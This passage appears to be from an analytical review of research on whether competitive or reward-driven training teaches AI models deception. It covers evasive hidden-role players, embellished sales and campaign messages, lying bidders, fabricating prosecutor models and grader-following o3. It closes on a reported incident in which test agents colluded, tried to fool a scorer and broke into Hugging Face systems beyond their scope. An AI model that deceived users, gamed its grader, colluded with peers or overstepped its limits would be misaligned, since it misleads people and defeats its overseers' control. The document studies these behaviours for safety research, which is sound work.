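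The players with something to hide changed how they deceived. The share of their speeches in which they accused someone they knew to be innocent rose from 22 per cent after imitation to 34 per cent after 180 updates. Over the same period, statements they knew to be false fell from 13 to 8 per cent. The rules can explain this shift, because other players can check a factual claim against the record of the game but can't easily refute a suspicion.

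The deception the model learned was also specific to one opponent. When the model played on the hidden side, its win rate against Gemma rose from 51.9 to 74.4 per cent, but against an unfamiliar model it stayed at 37.5. Its skill at finding hidden players did carry over, rising from 40.8 to 57.2 per cent against that same model. Facebook's negotiating agents had likewise learned to beat their training partner without getting better against people.

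### Evasiveness outside the game

He and colleagues then tested the model in 290 conversations unrelated to the games. The model played an assistant with a reason to hide bad news, such as a known fault in a product's zipper. Another language model played the human and judged the answers.

| Assistant's conduct | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
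| Stated something false | 62.1% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 30.8% |
| Concealed or equivocated | 22.4% | 27.2% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| Told the truth | 15.5% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 23.9% |

Rewarding wins did not make the assistant significantly less truthful than it had been after imitation. The assistant replaced many outright lies with evasions, just as the model had tended to make claims that were hard to refute in the games.

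This is better evidence for the pessimistic reading than the "uh-oh moment", because it concerns behaviour in many conversations rather than one striking sentence. A habit that was rewarded in the games appeared where that reward no longer applied. This could also matter in practice, since a customer may find an evasion harder to catch than a false statement. An optimist can reply that the designers chose games that reward concealment, and that other games might teach better habits.

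Hiding the fault still does not show that the assistant had learned a goal of deceiving people. The conversations gave it a reason to hide the fault, so a model that was merely good at following such incentives could have done the same. A conversation in which a frank answer best served the assistant's assigned purpose would be more revealing. If the trained model still hedged there, and did so more often than the same model before reinforcement learning, the games would have taught it a tendency that persists even when it is no longer useful.

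## Language models that compete for buyers, voters and bids

In Werewolf, the rules give some players a secret to keep, so a model that learns to deceive is playing as the designers intended. Selling a product or standing for election doesn't require deception, and designers can tell a model to stick to the facts. Language models still made false claims in two experiments where they competed for customers, votes and contracts. In the first, most kinds of misleading message became more common after training. In the second, every model made false claims to clients in most sessions before it had learned anything from competing.

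### Pitches, speeches and posts

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to turn Amazon product descriptions into sales pitches, candidates' biographies into campaign speeches, and news articles into social media posts meant to attract likes. The instructions for every task required the models to stay faithful to the source.

GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played an audience of 20 people. Each had a short biography, and some were film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each person read two messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the messages. They didn't see the source material, so they couldn't check the messages' claims.

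The same model wrote both messages, so it was competing against itself. In the first training method, rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou kept the message that most of the audience preferred and trained the model to imitate it and the reasoning behind it. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts. They applied both methods to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which each have about eight billion parameters. Training went through the examples only once, so there was no long series of moves and countermoves like the one in hide-and-seek.

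El and Zou used GPT-4o to detect misbehaviour, giving it each message with its source and a question. For disinformation, they asked whether the message contained any number or quantitative claim missing from the source. For populism, they asked whether the message used charged phrases such as "take back". Other questions covered deceptive selling and encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts.

The gain in the table is the trained model's score against its untrained version, in percentage points above 50. The first figure is for rejection fine-tuning and the second for text feedback. The last three columns give the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged.

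| Task and model | Gain | Behaviour | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.1 and 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Sales, Llama | 6.3 and 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Election, Qwen | 2.4 and 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | | Populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| Election, Llama | 4.2 and 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
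| | | Populism | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.4 and 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| Social media, Llama | 2.8 and 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten rows show more misbehaviour after training. One trained model, for example, advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78.

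The exception is Llama on social media, which won more likes while inventing fewer numbers. Success and deception also didn't rise together in Qwen's sales pitches, which became more misleading but hardly more successful.

The link looks tighter in the abstract than in the table. El and Zou report in the abstract that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales accompanied a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from Llama after text feedback. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism. The social media figures all describe one model, but they combine a gain of 7.5 percentage points with a relative rise of 188.6 per cent in disinformation, which is a rise of 3.1 percentage points.

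El and Zou checked their GPT-4o detector against human labels on 20 messages per question. It caught at least eight of the ten bad messages on four of the five questions, but only six of ten for unsafe encouragement. This check is too small to show how reliable the detector is for rare behaviour. If 1 per cent of pitches are deceptive and the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones, about half its flags are wrong, and ten honest examples are too few to rule out that error rate. Qwen's misrepresentation rose from about 9 pitches to 15 out of 1,024. The rise in its social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is stronger evidence. Each percentage is an average of three runs of the detector, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if the training were repeated.

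El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again won more often after training. Misrepresentation rose by 18.0 per cent on average and populism by 19.3 per cent, but election disinformation didn't rise on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The behaviour the models learned therefore depended partly on the audience, which fits the optimistic reading.

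Real people responded much as the simulated buyers had. In 925 comparisons of pitches Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback, they preferred the trained model's pitch 56.2 per cent of the time.

### Two bidders and a client

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had models bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder knows its own skills, costs and schedule, but the client sees only what the bidders write. In the paper's example, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and at least $3,500, and the other needs 10 days and at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise to meet both requirements. GPT-4o plays the client and is instructed to consider whether a bidder explicitly made that promise.

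GPT-4o also acts as an auditor, comparing each statement with the bidder's true profile. In a sample of 50 sessions, it agreed closely with two human experts about which statements were deceptive. The agreement score was 0.86, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The bidders were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2. Some were allowed to misrepresent themselves, while the others were told only to highlight their strengths. After a session, one of the two bidders reviewed the transcript and the outcome, then rewrote its own instructions. It did this only once, and the other bidder never revised its strategy. Ying and colleagues call this self-evolution, but the network's parameters didn't change. The table shows averages across the six models.

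| | Deception not mentioned: before | After | Deception allowed: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a false claim | 88% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| Turns with a false claim | 48% | 63% | 67% | 76% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% | 7% | 41% |

Before any revision, every model made a false claim in at least 84 per cent of sessions, even when its instructions didn't mention deception. After revision, they made false claims in 90–98 per cent of sessions, and their win rates rose from 0–12 per cent to 20–56 per cent.

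When the instructions didn't mention deception, the bidders' average win rate rose sixfold, while the number of false claims per session rose by only a tenth. Ying and colleagues conclude that the bidders learned to win by lying more skilfully, but the bidders may instead have become more persuasive in other ways.

The comparison may also be uneven. The "before" figures are the same as the results for single proposals, where neither bidder won more than 12 per cent of the time, so the client seems to have usually rejected both. In longer debates, one bidder always won, which makes the average win rate 50 per cent even without any revision. If the "after" sessions were debates, the change of format could explain much of the improvement. The single-proposal figures also don't fit the paper's own definitions, under which the first two rows of the table should be equal when each session has only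 one turn.

The paper describes deception as evolutionarily stable, meaning that once nearly everyone deceives, a newcomer with a different strategy does worse. A single revision by one bidder can't establish this.

The researchers also told some bidders not to lie. In this smaller test of ten scenarios, Gemini won every contract. However, when told not to lie, Gemini and Kimi each made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for bidders given no guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, although they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. By that definition, these bidders weren't honest, so the test doesn't show how well honest bidders would have done.

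### Competing or pleasing an audience

Neither experiment included a model trained to please the same audience without a rival, so it is hard to tell whether competition caused the deception or whether seeking approval was enough.

Suppose buyers would rate an honest pitch 6 out of 10 and an embellished one 7. If they see both, they choose the embellished pitch. A developer who has them rate each pitch separately and keeps the higher-rated one also keeps the embellished pitch. El and Zou's training selected the better of two drafts from the same model, so training without competition might have produced nearly the same examples. The designed incentive would then be approval from people who can't check the facts.

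Competition could still strengthen that incentive. If a buyer accepts any pitch rated 5 or higher, a lone seller gains nothing by embellishing a pitch that already scores 6. But if a rival's pitch scores 7, the honest seller loses the sale. A rival that keeps learning could also keep raising the score needed to win.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to making the missing comparison. In it, a model plays a prosecutor in cases from London's Old Bailey court and tries to persuade a simulated juror to convict, with no defence lawyer to oppose it. The prosecutor has a fixed list of evidence and three turns to speak, and its reward is almost entirely the change in the juror's estimated probability of conviction.

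After 100 training steps, Qwen3-4B raised that probability by 0.86 with a juror who started at 0.1, compared with 0.49 before training. It also fabricated more than six claims per case, up from about one. Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern. These results suggest that training can increase deception even without a rival.

The audience affected the result here too. The trained Qwen3-4B fabricated evidence in 73 per cent of cases when the juror started out undecided, and in nearly all cases with the sceptical juror. A listener who is hard to convince may therefore put some of the same pressure on a model as a rival does.

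These results can't isolate the effect of a rival, because the task, the training method and the measures all differ from El and Zou's. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same products with the same audience, one from ratings of single pitches and the other from choices between rival pitches. If both became equally persuasive but the second made more false claims, competition would have had an effect beyond that of the incentive to please.

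### Deception before training

The contest can't have caused the bidders' high starting rates, because the bidders had not yet learned from it. Earlier training and the instructions to win are more likely causes. Human writing contains plenty of advertising and boasting, so asking a model to win a customer may be enough to bring out similar behaviour.

Other work from 2026 also found high starting rates. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had models write product listings for an online marketplace. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features in 63 to 80 per cent of listings, despite instructions to be honest. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a sustainability game in which agents announce each move before making it. Their announcements didn't match their moves in 44 per cent of cases when they had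 no permission to lie, and in 65 per cent when they had it. Some mismatches may have been changes of plan, but permission seems to have amplified an existing tendency.

However, models don't always mislead people. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight models in a game where an adviser knows a number and benefits if the listener acts on a somewhat higher one. Left to themselves, the models stated the true number plus a fixed amount, rather than giving the vague advice that game theory predicts in equilibrium. If the adviser always adds 5, a listener who knows this can subtract 5 from 45 and recover the true number, 40. Vagueness would usually have left the models worse off, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do when vagueness benefits them.

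### When lying stops paying

Neither El and Zou nor Ying and colleagues checked whether deception would continue after it stopped helping the models, so neither study shows that the models learned deception as a goal. El and Zou tested their trained models on new products, candidates and articles, but embellishment could still win over the audience. A better test would use buyers who can see the product description and reject any pitch that departs from it.

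In the bidding experiment, the rewritten strategy is text, so deleting it restores the original agent. When the researchers asked the bidders about their deception, one Qwen agent wrote that it was "strictly following the system instructions to win the negotiation". Such explanations are weak evidence about what a model is doing, but the agent described deception as a means of winning.

Yang and colleagues came closer to the necessary test by making lies costly. Their marketplace can't verify a product's features, so it lowers a seller's reputation according to the rate of customer complaints, *D*. Reputation, *r*, runs from 0 to 1, and the penalty is

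*c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ)

where *c* sets the overall severity. The allowance τ protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. The term λ*r* makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, because the researchers assume that their customers are less likely to notice a false claim and complain.

In the experiment, τ was about 0.075 and λ about 3.6. If *c* is 0.5, an invented value, an honest seller with a complaint rate of 0.06 loses nothing. A dishonest seller with a rate of 0.175 loses 0.23 if its reputation is perfect, but only 0.14 if its reputation is 0.5, because a lower reputation means fewer sales.

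The models lied freely when their reputation stayed high whatever they did, but much less when lying lost them sales. This looks more like a strategy than a learned goal. But the change depended on a note sent to sellers whose reputation had fallen, prompting them to reconsider their behaviour. The models also hadn't been trained by competing in the marketplace, so the result doesn't show whether competitive training would make lying persist.

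Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, found a similar response to incentives. Their GPT-4o sellers earn $4 on a good product sold honestly and $6 on a poor one sold as good. Sellers can also back a listing with an $8 deposit, which they forfeit if a buyer proves that the description was false. If buyers successfully challenge a share *p* of the false listings that carry a deposit, lying about such a listing earns

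6 − 8*p*

on average. Honesty pays better once *p* exceeds 0.25.

With ratings alone, buyers bought an average of 45.8 misdescribed products per run. Adding the deposits cut this to 14.0, and both sellers and buyers did better. Without deposits, every seller planned to exploit the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt future sales.

Lei and colleagues also put the market under financial pressure by simulating a price war. False sales averaged 8.0 with deposits and 9.8 without them, so deposits had little effect on deception. Each average covers only five runs with widely varying results, but a price war may make deposits less effective by making honest sales less profitable.

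### Training against fabrication

Wei and colleagues found some evidence that training can leave a broader tendency to fabricate. After training on court cases, their prosecutor models also made up more claims when they had to persuade someone to view a house or follow nutrition advice, tasks they had not trained on. The behaviour spread to these tasks, but fabrication could still help the models persuade people there, so the result doesn't show that they would keep fabricating without a benefit.

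Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. The researchers showed the models their own fabricated claims and asked whether each was true. The models got worse at recognising the claims as false as training progressed, and made more mistakes when answering in the role of prosecutor. Counting every false statement as a lie would therefore overstate how much deception the models had learned.

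Wei and colleagues then tried to correct the behaviour. Describing acceptable and unacceptable tactics reduced misconduct at first, as did training on examples of honest persuasion. But the improvement faded when further training rewarded only persuasion. In some cases, the models named the forbidden tactics in their reasoning, then used them in their arguments anyway.

Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each type of misconduct in a case. When the juror's belief started at 0.1, persuasion could earn at most 0.9, so three types of misconduct would cancel the reward for complete success. After 200 steps, misconduct had fallen by more than half in both models. But persuasion improved less. For Qwen3-4B, the change in the juror's belief grew by 27 per cent, compared with about 76 per cent when only persuasion counted. Training first on honest examples from a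 stronger model improved the trade-off.

Penalties reduced coercive tactics more than they reduced false or distorted claims. The same model identified misconduct during training and measured it afterwards, so some of the improvement could reflect misconduct that it failed to flag. An independent judge could test that.

After being taught to recognise fabrications, the models did so with nearly perfect accuracy, but they used about as many dishonest tactics as before because the reward still depended only on persuading the juror.

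## What the cases share, where they differ, and which tests separate the readings

Researchers have asked different questions about different agents, so the results are hard to compare. The table sets the main cases side by side. In it, "stopped paying" means that researchers changed the situation so that the behaviour no longer helped the agent.

| Behaviour | Did the reward name it? | Did the designers foresee it? | Did it persist once it stopped paying? | Was there a control trained without competition? |
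|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiders lock ramps | No | It didn't surprise them | Not tested | Partly: agents trained to explore |
| Seekers ride on boxes | No | No | Not tested | Partly: the same agents |
| Hiders trap seekers to protect food | No | No | Not tested | No |
| Sumo agents sidestep and headbutt | No | No | Not tested | No |
| Apple gatherers tag rivals | No | Not recorded | Not tested | No |
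| Negotiators feign interest | No | Not recorded | Not tested | Partly: an imitation model |
| A self-taught coding model writes about outsmarting humans | No | No | Not tested | Partly: a model trained on human problems |
| Players of hidden-role games become evasive | No | Not recorded | Unclear | Partly: an imitation model |
| Models embellish pitches, speeches and posts | No | They looked for it | Not tested | No |
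| Marketplace sellers invent product features | No | They looked for it | Mostly not | No competitive training |
| Prosecutor models fabricate evidence | No | They looked for it | Unclear | No rival in training |
| Agents run past the coin | No | They set out to show it | Yes | No rival in training |
| Agents collect spare keys | No | They set out to show it | Yes | No rival in training |
| An agent follows the wrong leader | No | No | Yes | No rival in training |

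The reward doesn't name the behaviour in any of these cases, because researchers call behaviour emergent only when that is true. This similarity therefore can't favour either reading.

In three cases, agents clearly kept up a behaviour after it stopped being useful, but none of them had trained against a rival. Where agents did compete, researchers either didn't test whether the behaviour would continue once it stopped helping, or ran the test where it could still help. So no agent in the table is known to have acquired a lasting goal through competition. This is only weak evidence that competition doesn't instil such goals, because hardly anyone has looked.

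The partial controls have a similar gap, because researchers didn't count how often the comparison models in the negotiation and coding experiments behaved the same way. The table also can't show how common these behaviours are, because strategies that surprise designers are more likely to be published. The table omits KataGo's weakness to rings because it never earned the program any reward.

### What each reading predicts

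Six tests could fill the gaps.

| Test | If competition has instilled a goal | If the behaviour follows designed incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the incentive | The agent carries on, at a cost to itself | It stops, perhaps after a little retraining |
| Offer a choice between the reward and the suspected goal | It gives up reward | It takes the reward |
| Train a matched control without an opponent | The control is less likely to keep the behaviour | The two are alike if their incentives are alike |
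| Move the agent to a new task | The behaviour appears even where it doesn't help | It appears only where it helps |
| Record forecasts before training | Designers miss important behaviour | Designers anticipate most of it |
| Change what the agent believes about the reward | The behaviour stays the same | The behaviour follows the new belief |

### Removing the incentive and offering a choice

Researchers can remove an incentive before or after training, and the two experiments answer different questions. Baker and colleagues removed the walls from hide-and-seek and trained new agents, which helped to show where the strategies came from. To find out what an existing agent pursues, researchers have to keep its policy fixed and change only its surroundings, as Langosco and colleagues did with the spare keys.

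Gathering would suit the second kind of experiment. Researchers could take agents that learned to tag rivals when apples were scarce and put them in a field full of apples without further training. An agent that kept tagging rivals with apples in sight would be behaving like the key collectors.

The test can mislead if the agent can't tell that anything has changed. If researchers secretly stopped the seekers from climbing, a hider would have no reason to stop locking the ramps and would lose little by continuing. The change therefore has to be visible to the agent, and the old behaviour has to leave the agent worse off. An agent may also stop because unfamiliar surroundings have confused it, so researchers should check that it can still do other things well.

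To test how strongly an agent values keys for their own sake, researchers could place one spare key at various distances from its route in the game with keys and chests. At the discount factor Langosco and colleagues used, a detour of 500 steps would reduce the value of the reward still to come by about 39 per cent. An agent that wants keys only for opening chests should therefore refuse any detour. The longest detour an agent accepts would measure how much it values the key itself.

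However, the agent may simply prefer whatever is closer, brighter or easier to reach. Swapping the positions and appearance of the options would help rule this out.

### Training without an opponent

A control agent trained without an opponent never faces the problems an opponent creates, so it may end up less skilled. In Gathering, a control agent that never learned to hit a moving target would tag less, whatever its goals. A fair comparison has to match the agents' skill as well as their training time.

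Researchers could separate the effects by training three groups of agents. The first would face an opponent that learns from their encounters. The second would face saved copies of that opponent, in the same order, that don't adapt to the agent. The third would have no rival but could earn similar rewards for similar actions. If only the first group developed a lasting habit of tagging, the autocurriculum would be the likely cause. If the second group developed it too, having any rival would be enough.

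Large training runs are expensive, so the groups would probably be small. Suppose three agents trained with competition develop a behaviour and three controls don't. If competition made no difference and three of the six were going to develop the behaviour anyway, the chance that those three would be the ones trained with competition is 1 in 20. With five agents in each group, the equivalent chance is 1 in 252. Watching one trained agent play thousands of games doesn't make up for having few agents, because another run of the same training might have produced a different agent.

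### New tasks and recorded forecasts

A new task separates the readings only if the old behaviour is useless there, but it was still useful in the new tasks given to the hidden-role players and the prosecutor models.

If the behaviour disappears in a new task, the agent may have lost the skill rather than the goal. A hider that still had the goal of confining its rivals might be as clumsy with different walls as the fort builders were at building a shelter.

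Forecasts would test the claim that designers can work out the incentives in advance. Before training, the designers could list possible behaviours and publish a probability for each. A simple way to score a forecast is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the behaviour appears and 0 if it doesn't. A designer who had given box surfing a 10 per cent chance would have scored 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1. Saying 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

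But designers can't list a behaviour they haven't thought of, so the forecast needs an entry for "a useful strategy that is not on this list". In hide-and-seek, that entry would have been the most informative one. Good scores can also mislead, because designers who have read about box surfing will predict it next time even if they are no better at working out the consequences of an unfamiliar rule. They might also predict a behaviour accurately without knowing whether it will become a goal.

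### Changing what a model believes about the reward

The tests so far assume that researchers can create a situation where the reward and the suspected goal favour different actions. This is difficult if the agent's goal is the reward itself. Suppose a language model has learned to give whatever answers get high scores from its grader, an automated process. As long as the grader gives high scores for doing what the developers want, the model behaves exactly like one whose goal is to do what they want.

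More varied training can correct agents like the key collectors, but not a model that correctly predicts its grader. Such a model loses no reward anywhere, so training has nothing to correct.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, avoid the problem by changing what the model believes about the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

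They begin with a harmless choice, such as whether to write a piece of Python code with a loop or with a more compact form called a comprehension. Another model then writes thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and training manuals. In one set, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The researchers train one copy of the model on each set, then give both copies the same programming tasks. Let *R* be the share of answers that use comprehensions. The measure is

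*R* (grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − *R* (grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

If 80 per cent of one copy's answers use comprehensions and 30 per cent of the other's do, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The documents describe only what the grader and users prefer, because a model could simply imitate any model behaviour they described. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might have recognised a test and acted accordingly. They also found that changing only one party's preference didn't work. A model that learned the grader liked comprehensions could conclude that users liked them too, so it might write more of them to please the users.

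To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The measure usually identified whom each version had been trained to please, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this mainly to how they trained that version, because the original model already favoured the grader.

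They then examined four stages of a run that trained o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, without safety training. As training went on, the model more often followed the grader's preferences when they conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership. Its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear in short Python problems, but the evidence was mixed in two of the other task sets.

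Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the two were reversed.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
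|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the early model's odds of breaking its promise, but multiplied the late model's odds by about 68. The pattern was similar when a model had to falsify a report to complete its task.

They also tested models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests for reward. The average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to cheat. It rose much less in Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

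A low score on this measure can be misleading, because models sometimes fail to recall the invented documents during a task. A high score could reflect an unnoticed difference between the documents about the grader and those about other people. The score applies only to the kind of task tested, and it can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training.

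The late o3 result fits neither reading neatly. The model's behaviour followed its beliefs about the reward, as an optimist would expect, and it became more honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. But its honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader, so it might not last if the grader were mistaken or absent. The study did not compare models trained with and without rivals, so it gives no evidence that competition was the cause.

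The method could nevertheless help with the language models that competed for buyers and votes. Researchers could train one copy of a sales model on documents in which buyers reward embellishment and the grader rewards accuracy, and another on the reverse. If both copies embellished equally often, embellishment would look more like a habit or a goal in itself. The method wouldn't work on the hide-and-seek agents, which can't read and have no apparent concept of a grader.

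### When a change of setting reverses the result

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) examined how much an environment's design matters when the training method stays the same, using 11 language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model learned from its own answers, without competing, and another model rewarded it by predicting how satisfied a simulated user would be.

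Half the users were "gameable", meaning they would be pleased by advice that was bad for them. In the first environment, the model was a therapy chatbot for people with problems such as substance abuse. In another, it was a general chatbot advising people who were considering something harmful for the first time. In the last, it discussed politics with users who liked to hear their own views. The researchers measured how much more harmfully a model treated gameable users than others or, in the political case, how much more it flattered them.

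Larger models did less harm than smaller ones in the therapy environment (the correlation between size and harm was −0.84) but more in the general advice (+0.81) and politics (+0.72) environments.

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the general advice environment one step at a time. When they told the chatbot that it was a therapist, larger models no longer tended to do more harm. Also stating that a user was vulnerable had no reliable further effect. When they then removed differences in writing style, so that a gameable user no longer sounded more eager for approval, the results came close to those in the therapy environment. They suggest that larger models respond better to explicit warnings but are also better at noticing and exploiting a user's tone.

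Safety training helps explain the protection in the therapy environment. Two models of about 7 billion parameters without instruction or safety training became roughly as harmful there as the smallest chatbots. The reversal the study measured was in the effect of model size, although its title could suggest that safety training itself did harm in the other environments.

This is good evidence that details of an environment can matter as much as the reward. The models didn't have to do harm to score well, since some earned high scores in safer ways, such as by asking the user questions. But three of the models treated both kinds of user alike before training and behaved very differently from one another afterwards. A developer who had tested only the therapy chatbot would have concluded that larger models were safer.

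The users were simulated, and the largest model was small by current standards. The researchers found that the harm scores agreed well with human ratings, but a second model often disagreed with the one that supplied the rewards.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident isn't a self-play result, because the agents weren't playing against one another, but it raises the same question about what trained agents pursue. Investigators had the agents' written reasoning to help answer it.

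In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to use a particular software flaw to obtain a secret string. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood.

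METR's evidence contradicts Fortune's (2026) report in late July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The instructions limited each agent to the specified flaw, and many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One went ahead because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Fortune also reported that the AI was only completing a task, whereas OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that the agents' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

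The agents may still have been trying to get a good score. In its technical report, OpenAI describes their behaviour as reward hacking and says they were looking for solutions to the test. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. It had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined, allowing several motives for each.

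| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully. The AI agents that assigned them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

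A mistake by the agents provides better evidence than the labels. Within hours of making contact, they worked out how to produce the correct secret string for any task. But they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this check, but OpenAI hadn't included it, so they could have submitted the strings and received full marks.

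This resembles the test in which Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs. The agents' behaviour followed the reward they believed in rather than the one they would have received. But the incident, unlike the experiment, had no comparison group with the opposite belief. OpenAI could repeat the evaluation in a secure setting and tell half the agents exactly how it would score them. If those agents lost interest in the scorer, the search had been a means to a score. They might then cheat in the simplest way available, so the absence of a search wouldn't necessarily mean they were honest.

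For the 66 agents interested in infrastructure or credentials, access was plainly useful for finding out about the scorer. On the available evidence, it was therefore an instrumental subgoal rather than a sign of a drive for resources. A better test for such a drive would give agents a task they could solve honestly and leave credentials they didn't need within reach.

The agents' willingness to help one another is harder to explain by the score alone. Agents shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own attempts. Many volunteers had little to lose because they believed they had already disqualified themselves. "Our own utility maybe already near zero", one of them reasoned. Another agent, which still hoped to pass, removed its experiment shortly before submitting because the risk to its own task was too high.

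Even so, a pure score-seeker with nothing to lose would have no reason to help either. OpenAI says it trained its models to work together through an official tool, and that in rare cases they also learned to collaborate through improvised channels, which training then reinforced. In one of the training runs behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply. Helping peers may therefore have become a habit or a learned goal. To test this, researchers could see whether an agent that is likely to pass will help others when doing so lowers its own score.

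OpenAI also found that training had rewarded cheating. One agent, told to recreate a hidden program, found a way to read the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one training run. These incentives were also part of the training design, although OpenAI had not intended them.

The test itself added to the pressure. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This is a rough, unplanned test of removing the incentive, since agents with solvable tasks had less reason to look for another way to pass. The comparison isn't clean, because harder tasks also kept agents working for longer, which gave them more time to find the messages.

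OpenAI reports that the tendency to compromise outside systems fell more than 100-fold in preliminary tests with the instructions and software it uses in its products. That would be a large effect for a change that involved no retraining. But an agent would produce this result whether it had learned to respect limits or had concluded that it would be marked down for crossing them. Outsiders can't yet tell which, because METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained the main model.
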